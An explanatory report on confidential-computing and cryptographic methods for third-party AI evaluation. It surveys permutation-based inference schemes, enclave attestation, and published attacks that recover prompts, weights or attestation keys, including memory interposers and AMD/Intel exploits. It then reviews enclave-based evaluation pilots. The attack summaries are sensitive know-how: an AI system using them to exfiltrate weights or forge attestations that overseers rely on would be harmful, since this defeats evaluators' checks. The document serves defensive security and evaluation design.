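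Permutation can also hide weights from a cloud company. *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol* (Yuan, Zhang and Li, 2023) proposes STIP, a scheme for a developer, a server and a user who are all semi-honest. The developer shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix into secret orders, using three new orders per layer, and gives the shuffled weights to the server. The user gets the order for the inputs, the order for the outputs, and the embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors.

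The server runs the permuted model like any other, with no loss of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion weights and found STIP almost as fast as unprotected inference. They contrast STIP with CipherGPT, a two-party system that needed 25 minutes and 90 GiB of traffic to produce one token with GPT-2.

Yuan and colleagues base their security argument on the number of possible orders and on two measurements. The permuted weights of a GPT-2 model had a correlation of only 0.062 with the originals, and the permuted model wrote gibberish when they ran it directly. It did so only because it lacked the input and output orders; by their own theorem, the permuted model gives exactly the original answers when it has them. Anyone who holds the server's files and one user's files therefore has a complete working model, so the scheme depends on keeping the server's files separate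 from the users' files.

Yuan and colleagues also built their two services by fine-tuning open models. The ArrowMatch attack exploited this situation, though its designers did not test STIP. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) states that STIP's security "collapses for open-source models".

Permutation also fails to hide the evaluator's tests. In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from permuted activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Even when both the tokens and the numbers within each token's activation were in random order, they perfectly recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, depending on the model and layer.

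These models read text from left to right, so each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. An adversary who can run the model can therefore test guesses for one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 50-token prompt requires at most 5 million guesses instead of 10^250. Reordering the numbers in an activation doesn't prevent this, because the set of values still identifies the token.

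Thomas and colleagues conclude that the attack breaks PermLLM, STIP and a related scheme called Centaur. The attacker must be able to run the model, and the published version, *Hidden No More* (2025), limits the claim to models with open weights. In STIP and Centaur, however, the server can use its permuted copy of the model if it can also reconstruct the missing embedding layer. PermLLM's designers had tried to avoid the problem by showing the permuted values to the user instead of the model's owner. That protects the prompt better, but it gives the user what Li and colleagues needed to recover the weights.

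The STIP and Centaur papers also cite a theorem that, on average, a randomly mixed and permuted vector is no more strongly correlated with the original than a single number computed from the original would be. They take this to mean that little information survives. Thomas and colleagues point out that a single number can be enough to tell one token from all the others, so a low average correlation doesn't stop an adversary from identifying the input. *CENTAUR* (2024) also reports that existing reconstruction attacks failed on permuted values, but those attacks did not account for the permutation.

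### Proving which model produced an answer

As with homomorphic encryption, a dishonest developer could run a better-behaved model during the evaluation. Dong, Weng and colleagues note in *Fusion: Efficient and Secure Inference Resilient to Malicious Servers* that most schemes built to resist a malicious server still don't check the quality of the server's model.

A zero-knowledge proof can close this gap. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. To show that evaluators aren't getting a special model, the developer would also have to prove that its customers' answers come from the same committed weights.

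With such a proof, the evaluator sees only the outputs that the developer agrees to compute and prove. The evaluator therefore can't explore the model freely, and has to ask for any activation or gradient separately. In the simplest version, the developer also sees every test. The method is too slow for now. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, a 2026 paper on checks that need less computation, describes zero-knowledge proofs as still infeasible for large models.

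## Trusted hardware and the attacks on it

Enclaves avoid most of the slowdown of encrypted computation, because the processor computes on ordinary decrypted numbers while the hardware stops everyone else from reading them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that models can run in NVIDIA's newer enclaves at almost normal speed. But in 2025 and 2026 researchers repeatedly got past the chips' protection, sometimes with less than $200 of equipment.

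### From a key in the chip to the weights

Server processors offer two kinds of enclave. Intel's SGX isolates a single program. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. The hypervisor, the software that manages a server's virtual machines, can normally read all their memory, but TDX and SEV-SNP are designed to prevent this.

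*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains how an enclave can run a model without showing the weights to the host. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip at the factory. In NVIDIA's H100, only one small security processor can read this key, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The chip derives a second key from the secret key to sign statements about itself, and outsiders can check the signatures against the manufacturer's certificates.

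When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor creates a temporary encryption key for it. The processor uses this key to encrypt everything it writes to the server's memory modules and to decrypt whatever it reads back. Anyone who copies the contents of the modules gets only ciphertext.

The hardware then measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the program changes. It puts the hash in a signed statement called an attestation.

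Up to this point the weights have stayed encrypted on disk. A key-management service holds their decryption key, D, and releases it only after checking the attestation. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, keeps the private one and includes the public one, P, in the signed statement:

attestation = Sign(chip's key; hash of the software, P).

The service verifies the signature and checks that the hash matches that of the approved program. If both checks pass, it encrypts D with P and sends the result, which only the enclave can decrypt. The enclave then decrypts the weights and loads the model. The signature must cover P, because otherwise someone on the network could substitute their own public key and receive D.

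An evaluator can protect its tests in the same way, by checking the attestation and encrypting its prompts so that only the enclave can read them. If the program also measures the weights it loads, the evaluator can use the attestation to check that the same model answered every test.

### Auditing the program and keeping the key

An attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to check that the program is safe. The developer needs to know that it won't send out the decrypted weights, and the evaluator needs to know that it won't record the tests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load any model and contains no secrets, so that all parties can read its source code.

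If the developer compiles the program alone, an evaluator who has read the source still can't be sure that the compiled program matches it, because the developer could have added something. The best remedy is a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Each party can then compile the source independently and compare the results.

The developer also has to decide where to keep D. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient place, but the provider could then technically decrypt the weights, and so could a thief who took over the developer's administrator account. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids this risk, but the developer then has to write and secure the attestation checks itself. Running the service inside an enclave prevents anyone from obtaining D. This is difficult to build, though RAND's study effectively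 requires it for the most dangerous models.

If someone finds a flaw in an approved program, the developer has to remove that version from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old version and receive D legitimately.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only ordinary use of a model, not fine-tuning or interpretability research. An evaluator who wants activations or gradients needs a larger program, which takes longer to audit. If the evaluator may run any code inside the enclave, that code could copy out the weights. The hardware protects the weights from the host, but the developer needs separate limits on what the evaluator's code can send out.

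### Two ways of including a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, which are separate from the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the enclave to the GPU.

A GPU with native support has its own enclave, which receives encrypted weights, decrypts them internally and encrypts the results before they leave. The key service may release the key D directly to the GPU, and the main processor then only passes along data it can't read. Alternatively, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. The H100 uses this second arrangement, so it can't protect a model without a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine, which handles all the secret data before the GPU does. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has effectively defeated the GPU's protection as well.

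The other approach, bridging, works with GPUs that have no enclave. The server's hardware can restrict GPU access to the enclave on the main processor, or the operator can treat a whole virtual machine, with the GPU attached, as the enclave. The weights travel to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach isn't fully secure. A virtual machine also contains an operating system and background services, any of which may have flaws.

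On the H100, the weights are unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where access controls keep other software from reading them. Sources disagree about Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation. *CloakLM* (2026) states that the weights are unencrypted in Blackwell's memory too, because encrypting the memory would slow every access too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and the Blackwell benchmark paper state that Blackwell does encrypt its memory. NVIDIA's public documents leave many details undefined, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. Encryption matters less here than it would for ordinary memory modules, because a GPU's memory is sealed in the same package as the chip and is much harder to tap.

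The connections between GPUs may be a bigger concern. The H100s that Gu and colleagues tested had 80 GB of memory each, so a model with one terabyte of weights would need at least 13 of them. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so secure traffic has to go through the main processor instead. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave these links out of their analysis.

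### What the guarantee says

A careful version of the claim would be that the host's operator cannot read the weights if

- the manufacturer designed the chips correctly and kept its signing keys secret;
- the firmware (the built-in software that runs the chips' security functions) has no exploitable flaw;
- the approved program does only what its auditors think it does;
- nobody uses an attack that the manufacturer excludes from its threat model.

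Nobody knows how to decrypt properly encrypted weights without D, or how to forge a modern signature without the signing key. But no theorem covers the chip as a whole, including its firmware and the wires to its memory, so the overall guarantee depends on engineering. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims only to make reading an enclave no longer "an economically or logically viable attack" for whoever controls the machine.

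Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, studied NVIDIA's system by intercepting messages between its components, because most of the firmware is secret. They could not determine which of two security processors sets up the GPU's protected mode. NVIDIA had identified one in a talk and the other in its patents. Both processors are inside the trusted area, so the answer doesn't affect security, but the uncertainty shows how little an independent auditor can verify.

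NVIDIA's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package to probe it, which could easily destroy the chip. It also excludes denial of service, since a host can always switch the machine off.

### Why the encrypted memory leaks

The most damaging attacks of 2025 targeted the memory modules, which plug into the server's main board. Servers encrypt this memory deterministically. If K is the key, a the address in memory and m the data, the memory stores

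c = E(K, a, m),

and nothing else affects c. The same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose an enclave stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, and an observer sees the ciphertexts 7F, C2 and 7F in turn. Even without the key, the observer knows that the first and third answers were the same. If the observer ever learns that 7F meant "yes", it can read every later answer at that address. The attack works only for data with few possible values, because otherwise the ciphertexts rarely repeat.

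Deterministic encryption also helps an attacker who wants to change the data. If the attacker puts an old ciphertext back at its original address, it still decrypts to valid data, and the processor can't detect that it is out of date.

Intel's older SGX for personal computers didn't have this weakness because, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, its encryption also depended on a value that changed with every write. Chip makers dropped this value for servers so they could encrypt much more memory, up to a terabyte instead of 512 MB.

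### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. The attacker needs physical access to install it, and control of the server's system software.

The Battering RAM device redirects protected memory addresses to locations the attacker controls. It behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks that manufacturers added after an earlier attack. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, says the device costs under 50 euros.

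WireTap reads memory traffic without altering it. Its designers extracted an SGX attestation key from a machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully trusted. They told The Hacker News (2025) that the two attacks exploit complementary properties of deterministic encryption, with WireTap mainly breaking secrecy and Battering RAM mainly integrity.

Both work only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the listening attack to DDR5, which current servers use. Earlier work had estimated that such a set-up would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

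| Attack | Memory | Equipment | Protection broken | What the attacker got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Ordinary equipment sold online | Intel SGX | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Intel attestation keys and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

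For a developer, the stolen attestation keys are worse than any single value read from memory, because the service that holds D identifies an enclave only by its signed statement. Someone with a stolen key can sign a statement that describes the approved program while running a different one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such forgery among the main risks to a model.

Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's protection without attacking the GPU itself. An outsider who checks a confidential GPU relies on the virtual machine that controls it, and Chuang and colleagues could now forge that machine's attestation. They presented the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran software for using a language model outside any enclave while passing NVIDIA's checks.

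### The manufacturers' reply

In its response, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD took the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

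In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves should protect against. A cloud company owns its servers, and sellers advertise enclaves as protection from that company. Descriptions of the threat model are also confusing. Gu and colleagues include an adversary who has physical access to the server and may read its memory, and they exclude only more sophisticated physical attacks.

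The manufacturers' position is consistent if one assumes that servers stand in guarded data centres and that the operator keeps out anyone who would physically tamper with them. But Chuang and colleagues found that many users, especially in the cryptocurrency business, had bought enclaves to avoid having to trust the operator. A developer who sends weights to someone else's data centre could easily make the same mistake of relying on an enclave for protection against the operator.

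### DDRop and freshness

The redesigned DDR5 memory made Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a different way to tamper with DDR5. Its interposer contains $159 of parts and takes minutes to install. The attacker does the rest from software.

The device drops selected writes to memory, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone blocks a new line, the reader finds the old one and cannot tell that it is out of date. SGX for servers, TDX and SEV-SNP all lack freshness, the property that would prevent this.

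On TDX, an attacker could read another virtual machine's protected memory in the default mode, but not in a stronger mode that adds cryptographic checks on the memory. In both modes, attackers could forge the attestation of their own virtual machine, which would then pass as the approved one whatever program it contained. The stronger mode therefore doesn't fully protect a developer whose key service relies on attestation. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls the attack the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

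De Meulemeester and colleagues name three groups who might get the necessary access: insiders at a data centre, people who tamper with the hardware before delivery, and authorities who can legally compel access.

### Attacks from software alone

The exclusion of physical attacks would matter less if enclaves reliably withstood a hostile operator who never opens the server. Manufacturers do promise this, since the hypervisor is the main adversary in their threat models. Researchers have nevertheless broken AMD's SEV-SNP several times using only software:

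- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, exploited deterministic encryption without touching the memory modules, and read encryption keys and passwords from protected machines.
- *RMPocalypse*, also from 2025, bypassed attestation and extracted all of a virtual machine's secrets, with a success rate of 100%.
- *StackWarp* interfered with protected machines on AMD processors up to the fully patched Zen 5 generation. Its designers recovered a private key and got past a password check.
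- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the secret from which one older server chip, EPYC Milan, derives its attestation keys.
- *Mior* (2026), published in September, let a malicious hypervisor read and change protected memory or forge valid attestations.
- *SKYFALL* recovered data from protected machines through traces left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

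All six concern AMD, but Gu and colleagues also cite several published flaws in Intel's TDX. Unlike the memory attacks, many flaws of this kind can be fixed with an update. Intel's attestation reports whether a machine is up to date, so a key service can refuse machines with known flaws, though it can't screen for undisclosed ones.

An extracted signing secret is a longer-lasting problem, because software updates don't change a secret built into the chip. As the title of *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* suggests, a machine may prove that it is up to date and still be insecure. The developer would have to stop trusting that type of chip, or at least any chip an attacker might have handled.

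### Side channels that reveal weights

Most of these attacks took keys, passwords or whole regions of memory. Side-channel attacks can aim at the weights directly.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, recovered weights from an SGX enclave without physical access. The adversary controlled the operating system and knew the program, but didn't need the model's output probabilities. The attack exploited the model's non-linear steps. Common software for computing exponentials runs different code for large and small numbers, and the operating system can observe which parts of memory the enclave uses. This reveals information about the number, and therefore about the weights that produced it.

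Spielman and colleagues recovered all the first-layer weights of a small network with 11 inputs, with an average error below 1%, from about 20 runs per weight. With 55, the recovered weights were accurate to more than five decimal places. They recovered the deeper layers only partly and under certain conditions. Even if the method worked on every layer of a one-terabyte model, 20 runs for each of its 500 billion weights would total 10 trillion.

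Intel does not consider this kind of leak a fault in SGX and leaves programmers to prevent it. Cryptographers have long written code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Spielman and colleagues surveyed popular machine-learning libraries and found many functions that lack this protection. An auditor of an enclave program therefore has to check whether its memory accesses depend on secrets, as well as what it sends out.

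Other researchers have tried to read weights from a chip's power consumption. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) found this much harder than recovering a cipher key. According to the paper, nobody had recovered every layer of a realistic model from a small device such as a phone or sensor. The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers but depended little on the total number of weights. If each additional layer only doubled the measurements, 80 more layers would multiply them by about 10^24. This is encouraging for language models, which have dozens of layers, but it concerns only one family of attacks on small devices.

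Encrypted memory can also leak weights. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing ciphertexts.

Side channels have so far been a slow way to steal a large model. An attacker who can break an enclave would find it easier to read the decrypted weights from memory or to obtain D with a forged attestation. Either method would give an exact copy of the model, however many layers it has.

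### Location checks and new hardware

Nobody can repair the memory encryption in existing servers, so some operators now check where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues describe services that release secrets only to hardware in a known data centre, or only to individual processors on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device on the machine.

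Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of chip, but not the building the chip is in. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate enclave to a compromised machine while the customer still received a valid attestation. Sardar's team tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately. A list of approved processors would help only if the key service could verify which processor it was connected to.

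A lasting fix requires new processors. Intel's next server chip, Diamond Rapids, will have memory encryption and TDX. *Diamond Rapids*, an August 2026 presentation by Sistla, one of the chip's architects, mentions neither freshness nor protection against replayed data, though Intel might add these without advertising them. Intel is also dropping SGX from server chips after Diamond Rapids to concentrate on TDX, according to the October Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Existing SGX machines will have support into the early 2030s, so servers with deterministic encryption will probably remain in use for years.

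### When the developer is the host

If the developer runs the model on its own servers and the evaluator connects remotely, the interposer attacks add almost no risk to the weights, because only the developer, which already owns them, has physical access to the machines. An enclave can still protect the weights from hackers who take over a server, and from employees who have no other way to reach them. This helps only if the developer also secures its other copies, since Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an insecure backup can defeat the arrangement. For the most dangerous models, they suggest training inside an enclave too, so that even the developer's staff never hold the weights in readable form.

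The evaluator carries most of the hardware risk in this arrangement. It relies on attestation to show that the developer can't read its tests and hasn't substituted a better-behaved model. A developer with an interposer and control of the server could undermine both assurances for less than $1,000. This would be deliberate fraud that the company's own engineers might expose, which is a much stronger deterrent than the price of the equipment. An evaluator that considers the risk serious could ask for the servers to be kept in a third party's data centre, or inspect them before and after the tests.

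### When the developer does not trust the host

The risks reverse when the model runs on someone else's machines, such as the evaluator's servers or a foreign cloud. The host holds both the encrypted weights and the hardware that decrypts them, and it can work on that hardware in private for as long as it likes.

Enclaves still protect the weights reasonably well against a semi-honest host. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, but they depend on a modified operating system, so a host that runs the agreed software can't carry them out as published. The protection is much weaker against a malicious host. The parts for an interposer cost between $50 and $1,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model. Research and skilled labour add to that, but DDRop's circuit diagrams and firmware are public. The attack is therefore probably economically viable when a valuable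 model runs on a malicious host's machine.

A large cloud company falls between these cases. It would lose customers if it stole a model, and it guards its buildings, so the developer mainly has to worry about a bribed technician, tampered hardware or a government order. An enclave with current updates protects a model substantially better than an unprotected server does against outside hackers and ordinary staff without physical access.

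The developer can limit the damage by releasing D only during a test, logging each request and taking the key service offline afterwards. These steps don't recover weights that someone has already copied. The host can keep the encrypted file after the test ends, and anyone who later obtains D through a flaw in the key service or in an old approved program can decrypt it.

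## Outside evaluations run inside enclaves

In 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite became the first closed, frontier-class AI model that outsiders tested inside an enclave. The evaluators tried to keep their prompts secret from Google, and they received only the model's answers. Tools that read a model's activations have also run inside enclaves, but on a model whose weights are public. Nobody has yet published a trial in which outsiders used such tools on a closed, frontier-class model inside an enclave.

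### The 2024 trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, organised an earlier trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They wanted to test whether two organisations could agree on an evaluation and run it without one revealing its model or the other its tests. The trial used only public material, according to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests.

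Each organisation put its asset on its own server, along with a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks, and both organisations read and approved it. The real model and questions then travelled over encrypted connections to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave, which combined an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100, ran the code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

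The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the evaluation and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes preparing and approving the computation, which used five questions and a model that everybody already knew. Participants found that the process showed them too much technical detail, and some wanted a simple sign of security, like the lock icon in a web browser.

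The trial didn't test how well the method would protect a closed model, because reviewers could see GPT-2's entire architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. Trask and colleagues also warned that a model spread over many GPUs might leak information through the timing of messages between them.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and private prompts

An evaluator who tests a closed model through its public interface has to send the developer every prompt in readable form. If the prompts end up in training data, even by accident, later models may score well because they were trained on the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers studying deeper access have concentrated on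 the developer's security and often overlooked the evaluator's privacy.

The idea of putting a private model and a private benchmark in the same enclave dates to at least *TRUCE* (2024). Before the Gemini pilot, the industry consortium MLCommons had evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in a Google Cloud enclave, according to Trask and colleagues. The pilot applied the idea to a frontier-class model, and both the model owner and the evaluator had real secrets to protect.

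| Participant | What it did | What the design let it see |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Supplied the weights and the code that runs them | Neither the prompts nor the answers |
| Google Cloud | Hosted the enclave; signed and checked its attestation | Encrypted data only |
| MLCommons | Supplied prompts from its AILuminate safety benchmark | Its own prompts |
| AVERI | Encrypted those prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them | The prompts and answers, but not the weights |
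| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Ran a second evaluation with its own prompts | Its prompts and the answers, but not the weights |

The AILuminate prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The enclave for the AILuminate run was a single Google Cloud virtual machine with Intel TDX and one 80 GB H100. The Singapore institute tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

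OpenMined's program PySyft coordinated the work, which follows these steps:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. Each party requests an attestation and checks which software is running.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions to develop against.
4. Each party uploads its code and its secret asset, and may black out parts of the code.
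5. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party the two have agreed on.

The blacked-out code in step 4 creates a problem, because nobody should approve a program they can't read. Trask and colleagues solve it with a list of permitted functions. Hidden code may add or multiply grids of numbers, for example, but it may not call any function that opens a network connection. The software certifies that the hidden lines use only functions on the list, so the other party knows the code can't send that party's data out, even without knowing what the code does.

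This was a black-box evaluation because AVERI received only the model's answers, not its activations or logits. The pilot's contribution was protecting the prompts. Trask and colleagues published no scores or measured running times, so outsiders can judge only the procedure. The participants also wrote the report, and its lead author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined.

### What AVERI could not check

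The permitted-functions method didn't cover all of Gemini's code because Google's software for running the model uses proprietary functions, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work for the pilot. AVERI knew it could not inspect some of the code and accepted this. But that code belonged to Google, which was not supposed to see the prompts, and it ran in the enclave where they were decrypted. Google's model server received the prompts through a channel inside the machine rather than over a network, which makes an accidental leak less likely but doesn't rule out a deliberate one.

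AVERI also couldn't compile an identical copy of the enclave's operating system for comparison, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google does publish the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process.

Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation in the pilot. In the general method, each participant checks the attestation independently, without relying on a central service. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot's approach required participants to place more trust in Google.

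Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) left these caveats out of the public announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, writing that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report supports the weaker claim that Google could not see the prompts if its unread code, its operating system and its verification service all worked as described and nobody attacked the hardware.

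### Google as both model owner and host

Trask and colleagues base the enclave's guarantee on the assumption that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude. In this pilot the cloud provider also owned the model, which affects the protection of the two secrets very differently.

The weights were at little risk because the developer hosted the model. AVERI connected remotely and received only answers, so an ordinary public interface would have protected the weights in much the same way. The pilot is therefore poor evidence that a developer can safely run its model on someone else's machines.

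The prompts were more exposed, because Google owned the servers, wrote part of the software and vouched for the enclave. The main independent safeguards were Intel's and NVIDIA's chips. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. But the TEE.fail attack defeated both companies' attestation with under $1,000 of equipment, so a dishonest host would not have needed the manufacturers' help to get around it.

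The enclave still protects well against the most likely kind of benchmark leak, in which someone copies logged prompts into a training set without noticing. A contract that forbids logging depends on every employee and every program following it, whereas Google would have had to cheat deliberately to defeat the enclave.

*Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, by the enclave company Mithril Security, describes AIGovTool, a prototype for lending a model to someone who runs it on their own machines. The model's owner has to trust hardware in the borrower's possession. The demonstration ran COVIDNet, a small medical model, in an Intel SGX enclave. Before each answer, the enclave checks with the owner's server that the borrower has queries left. If the owner shuts the server down, the model stops answering.

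A quota and an off-switch are useful only against a borrower who can't open the enclave, because neither has any effect once someone has copied the weights out. The borrower has physical possession of the processor, and researchers have since broken SGX with an interposer that costs about $50.

### Linking the audit to the model in use

A good test result means little if the company then gives its customers a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that links the test result to the model customers use. The developer and the auditor load the encrypted model, test code and test data into an enclave. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, which isolates the code from the rest of the system, and releases a single overall score. It also signs a statement that ties the score to hashes of the model and the tests, and publishes it in a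 public log.

When the developer later offers the model to customers, it loads the weights into another enclave. This enclave computes the weights' hash and stops if it doesn't match the hash in the log. Each customer gets a signed record linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its score. If the model misbehaves despite a good score, the customer can show the record to a regulator.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, because the enclave had little memory and no GPU. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The protocol can prove that one model is a compressed version of another, but this gap suggests that an audit of the compressed version may not describe the original well.

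Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, so everyone had to trust Amazon as both the host and the hardware vendor. They suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also puts the secrets in more places, and a flaw in any one of the enclaves would expose them.

Large AI companies don't yet offer their customers this kind of proof. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, found that neither Google's main service for Gemini nor Amazon's equivalent service offers customers enclave-protected answers. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such option. A Gemini customer therefore can't use attestation to confirm they are getting the model AVERI tested.

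### Instruments and egress control

The evaluations described so far returned only answers or scores. To let evaluators see more, a developer has to decide which of the model's internal values may leave the enclave, and how many.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, examined how outsiders could study a model's internals securely. At the time, they considered it unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. Tlaie and colleagues then proposed a full architecture in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. It has three layers:

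- an enclave runs the model;
- a standard set of instruments lets the evaluator request measurements without reading the weights;
- an egress pipeline restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave.

Pour Demain, the Brussels think tank where Tlaie works, has described instruments for four types of analysis. An evaluator could record activations, or alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes (steering). In models that send each token to only a few specialised parts, called experts, the evaluator could track which experts handle which tokens. The evaluator could also compute gradients with respect to the input.

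In the 2024 trial and the Gemini pilot, people had to approve the code for each evaluation. A fixed set of instruments could avoid a lot of this review, because the developer could decide once what each instrument may return.

The amount of data leaving the enclave depends greatly on how much of the analysis runs inside it. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model is lying in each of 3,000 replies, each 500 tokens long, using activations from one layer that produces 4,096 numbers per token. Exporting all the activations would release 6.1 billion numbers, or about 12 GB at two bytes each, which is three quarters of the size of Llama-3-8B. If the enclave averaged each reply's activations and compressed them to 256 numbers, as Goyal and colleagues did for their lie detector, it would release 768,000 numbers. If it also ran the detector and exported only the verdicts, it would release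 3,000 values.

An AI model could do some of this analysis inside the enclave. *Auditor in a box* describes a working tool in which both parties agree on commands and an open-source language model carries them out on private data inside an enclave. The tool examines data, but a similar arrangement could let a model read activations and output only its conclusions. The evaluator would then have to trust the model's analysis, because the evaluator could no longer check the activations directly.

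A limit on the volume of output is easy to enforce, but an evaluator could still make an approximate copy of the model. Steering adds to this risk because it lets the evaluator choose some of the values that enter a layer, which makes it easier to solve for the layer's weights from its outputs. The developer therefore has to control the instruments' inputs as well as their outputs.

The architecture's designers say that the egress pipeline "bounds extraction risk". They support this with a formal threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks, but they don't prove a limit on how much a given quantity of activations can reveal about the weights. They call the enclave technology production-ready, but say the instruments are a design that still needs to be implemented and tested.

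### A test on GLM-5.1

In 2026 Pour Demain put part of this design into practice. It ran GLM-5.1, a public model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs, and read the model's activations as it ran. Tinfoil supplied the enclave service, and its staff reported the results in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). They have a commercial interest in the method, but they also explain why it was slow.

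The test shows that enclaves can handle models with hundreds of billions of weights, a question Tlaie and Farrell left open in 2025. It doesn't show that the scheme would stop a determined evaluator from extracting a closed model, because GLM-5.1's weights weren't secret.

| Part of the architecture | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Enclave for a closed model | Google's pilot, on one GPU |
| Enclave for a very large model | Pour Demain's test, on a public model |
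| Recording activations | Working, with the open-source tool vLLM-Lens |
| Access rules and export controls | Demonstrated by Pour Demain, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma |
| Input gradients and expert tracking | Proposed as instruments |
| Standard interface for different developers' models | Designed |
| Limit on what exported values reveal about the weights | Not proved |

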